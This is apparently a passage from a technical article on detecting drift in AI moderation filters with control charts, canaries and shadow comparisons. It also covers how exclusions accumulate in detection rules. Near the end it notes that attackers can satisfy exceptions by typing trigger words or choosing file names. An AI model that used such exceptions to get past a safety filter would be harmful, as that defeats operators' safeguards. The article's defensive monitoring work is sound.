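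These are starting points and can mislead. If the filter has tightened on a topic the canaries don't cover, they stay flat and the pattern looks like a traffic shift. Comparing the live filter with the frozen one settles this, because the two would disagree if the live filter had tightened. Several causes can also act at once. *What Changed?* (2026) allows for doubt by letting its monitor report "incomparable" as well as a change in the inputs or a change in the right answers. It also warns against comparing two periods on anything that increases with time. For example, a classifier that could read request numbers would separate January's blocks from June's perfectly even if nothing had changed.

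Franck and colleagues mention recalibrating on recent data after an alarm, but think consulting experts in the subject is probably better. They would ask, for example, whether someone updated the model and whether new kinds of object have appeared. In their own test, the new objects were birds and planes, which they had left out when training a classifier on vehicles and animals. A moderation team might learn from a biologist that a new laboratory technique has a name that sounds like a weapon.

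### A budget for false alarms

An operator with 20 languages and ten topics has 200 slices to watch. If each slice has a weekly chart that averages one false alarm in 500 weeks, the team gets about 21 false alarms a year. A team that can investigate only four a year needs each chart to average one false alarm in 2,600 weeks. By the formula above, that raises the limit from about 2.3 to 3.1 units of noise, which typically delays an alarm by less than a week in the example with 400 audited blocks.

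No operator could audit 400 blocks a week in every slice, though, because that would be 80,000 a week for a filter that blocks only 10,000 requests a month. The charts for slices have to use signals that take less work to collect, such as block counts, and reviewers can then read blocks from the slices whose charts raise an alarm.

A slice also needs enough blocks for a rise to stand out. If it normally has m blocks a week, the count varies by about √m through chance. To detect a rise at least twice that size, the slice needs about four blocks a week for a doubling, 16 for a 50% rise, and 100 for a 20% rise. The operator can merge smaller slices or count their blocks monthly.

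For a slice that averages four blocks a week, Bourazas's formula for counts gives the amount to subtract each week if the operator wants to detect a doubling to eight:

(8 − 4) / (ln 8 − ln 4) = 5.77

At four blocks a week the total falls by 1.77 on average, and at eight it rises by 2.23. One person retrying a blocked request ten times would distort such a small count, so counting affected users is better than counting blocks.

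*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) describes how to control the expected share of alarms that are false across many charts. This suits an operator whose filter updates can affect dozens of languages at once, because the team can accept two false alarms among 20 more easily than two out of two. Gandy and Lau also let a chart keep running after an alarm, but cap its total. When the operator fixes the filter, the total falls, and the operator can see that the repair worked.

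### Who acts on it, and where a small team should start

An alarm about a sudden jump should go to an engineer who can undo the latest release within hours. Creep can wait for a weekday, but it needs both someone who can change the filter and someone who is responsible for violations the filter misses. Sudden improvements should be checked too. *MOSS* raises an alert when quality jumps upwards, because a data fault is more likely than a real gain.

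A small team that builds on another company's model through an API can't see the filter's scores or freeze a copy of the filter. The team can still use most of the methods, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

| Method | Main cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Log refusals, reason codes and switches to another model | Some programming | The block rate, by topic |
| Send a few hundred canaries and some should-refuse controls each week | API fees | Whether the provider's filter has changed |
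| Read 100 random blocks a month | About three hours | The wrong-block share, within 8 to 10 points |
| Have a stronger model re-read all blocks | API fees, plus human labels to correct it | A more precise share |
| Run an open moderation model in the shadow | Computing and upkeep | A reference that the provider can't change |

Most small teams could stop after reading the blocked requests. An open moderation model helps distinguish a change in the provider's filter from a change in the requests, even though it is not an earlier version of that filter. If the provider blocks more requests while the open model flags as many as before, the provider's filter has probably changed. The team can't fix the filter, but it can send the provider the newly blocked canaries.

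### Measuring missed harm before loosening the filter

A confirmed rise in wrong blocks doesn't necessarily mean the operator should loosen the filter. In the shadow comparison described earlier, June's filter wrongly blocked about 3,490 more requests per million than January's and caught about 110 more violations. Going back to January's filter would reverse both changes. That may be worthwhile if the violations are insults, but not if they are requests for help with a pathogen.

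The operator must measure both effects on the same requests. It can run the proposed looser filter alongside the live one, without acting on its decisions, and label the requests it would newly allow. Violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so the operator also needs a test set of known ones. Confirming a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 85% takes about 680 fresh examples before the change and 680 after. Over the longer term, the operator can keep a second cumulative sum on the detection rate, as *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) did for the share of cancers that a model found.

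Comparing harm before and after a change is less reliable, because what people post can change at the same time. In the first quarter of 2025, while Meta was trying to reduce mistaken removals, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to that effort and partly to people sharing more such content, but didn't say how much each contributed. Prevalence rose again between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to real-world events. A shadow comparison avoids this problem because both filters process the same day's traffic.

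If neither version is acceptable, the operator can undo only the part of the update that causes most of the wrong blocks, or rewrite the rules and retrain, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August.

### The opposite creep

Repairs for over-refusal can accumulate too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding signs of an attack in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers add an exclusion so that the rule ignores a particular program or folder.

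Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions stayed in force for at least three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when a rule was the collection's only defence against a technique as when other rules also covered that technique.

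One rule detects programs that load a component for handling Windows backup copies, which ransomware does just before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022 the rule gained exclusions for everything in the two standard program folders, and they were still there three and a half years later. According to a comment, users should replace these exclusions with the exact applications they run.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts. About three quarters of the removals came within a year, which fits this explanation, but the study did not test it. The counts are approximate, since a single rater confirmed 83% of the detected additions he could decide on. The collection also isn't any one company's security system, and the study could not determine which exclusions were mistakes.

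A moderation filter can acquire exceptions in the same way. After complaints from teachers, an operator might tell its reviewer model to allow questions that mention a biology class, but anyone can type those words. Similarly, in the security rules, an attacker with no special access could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file locations just by choosing a file name. For the filter, an exception tied to a verified school account would be harder to exploit.

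Both kinds of creep can happen in the same filter. Patches made after incidents block more harmless requests, while exceptions added after complaints let more violations through, so the block rate may not change. Wrongly blocked users sometimes complain, but people who get a forbidden answer have no reason to.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving exclusions an expiry or review date, starting with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. These made up about 12% of the file-location exclusions in their data. An operator could set such dates for both its exceptions and its emergency tightenings. When a date arrives, the operator can run a copy of the filter without that change in shadow mode and label the requests that get different verdicts from the two versions.
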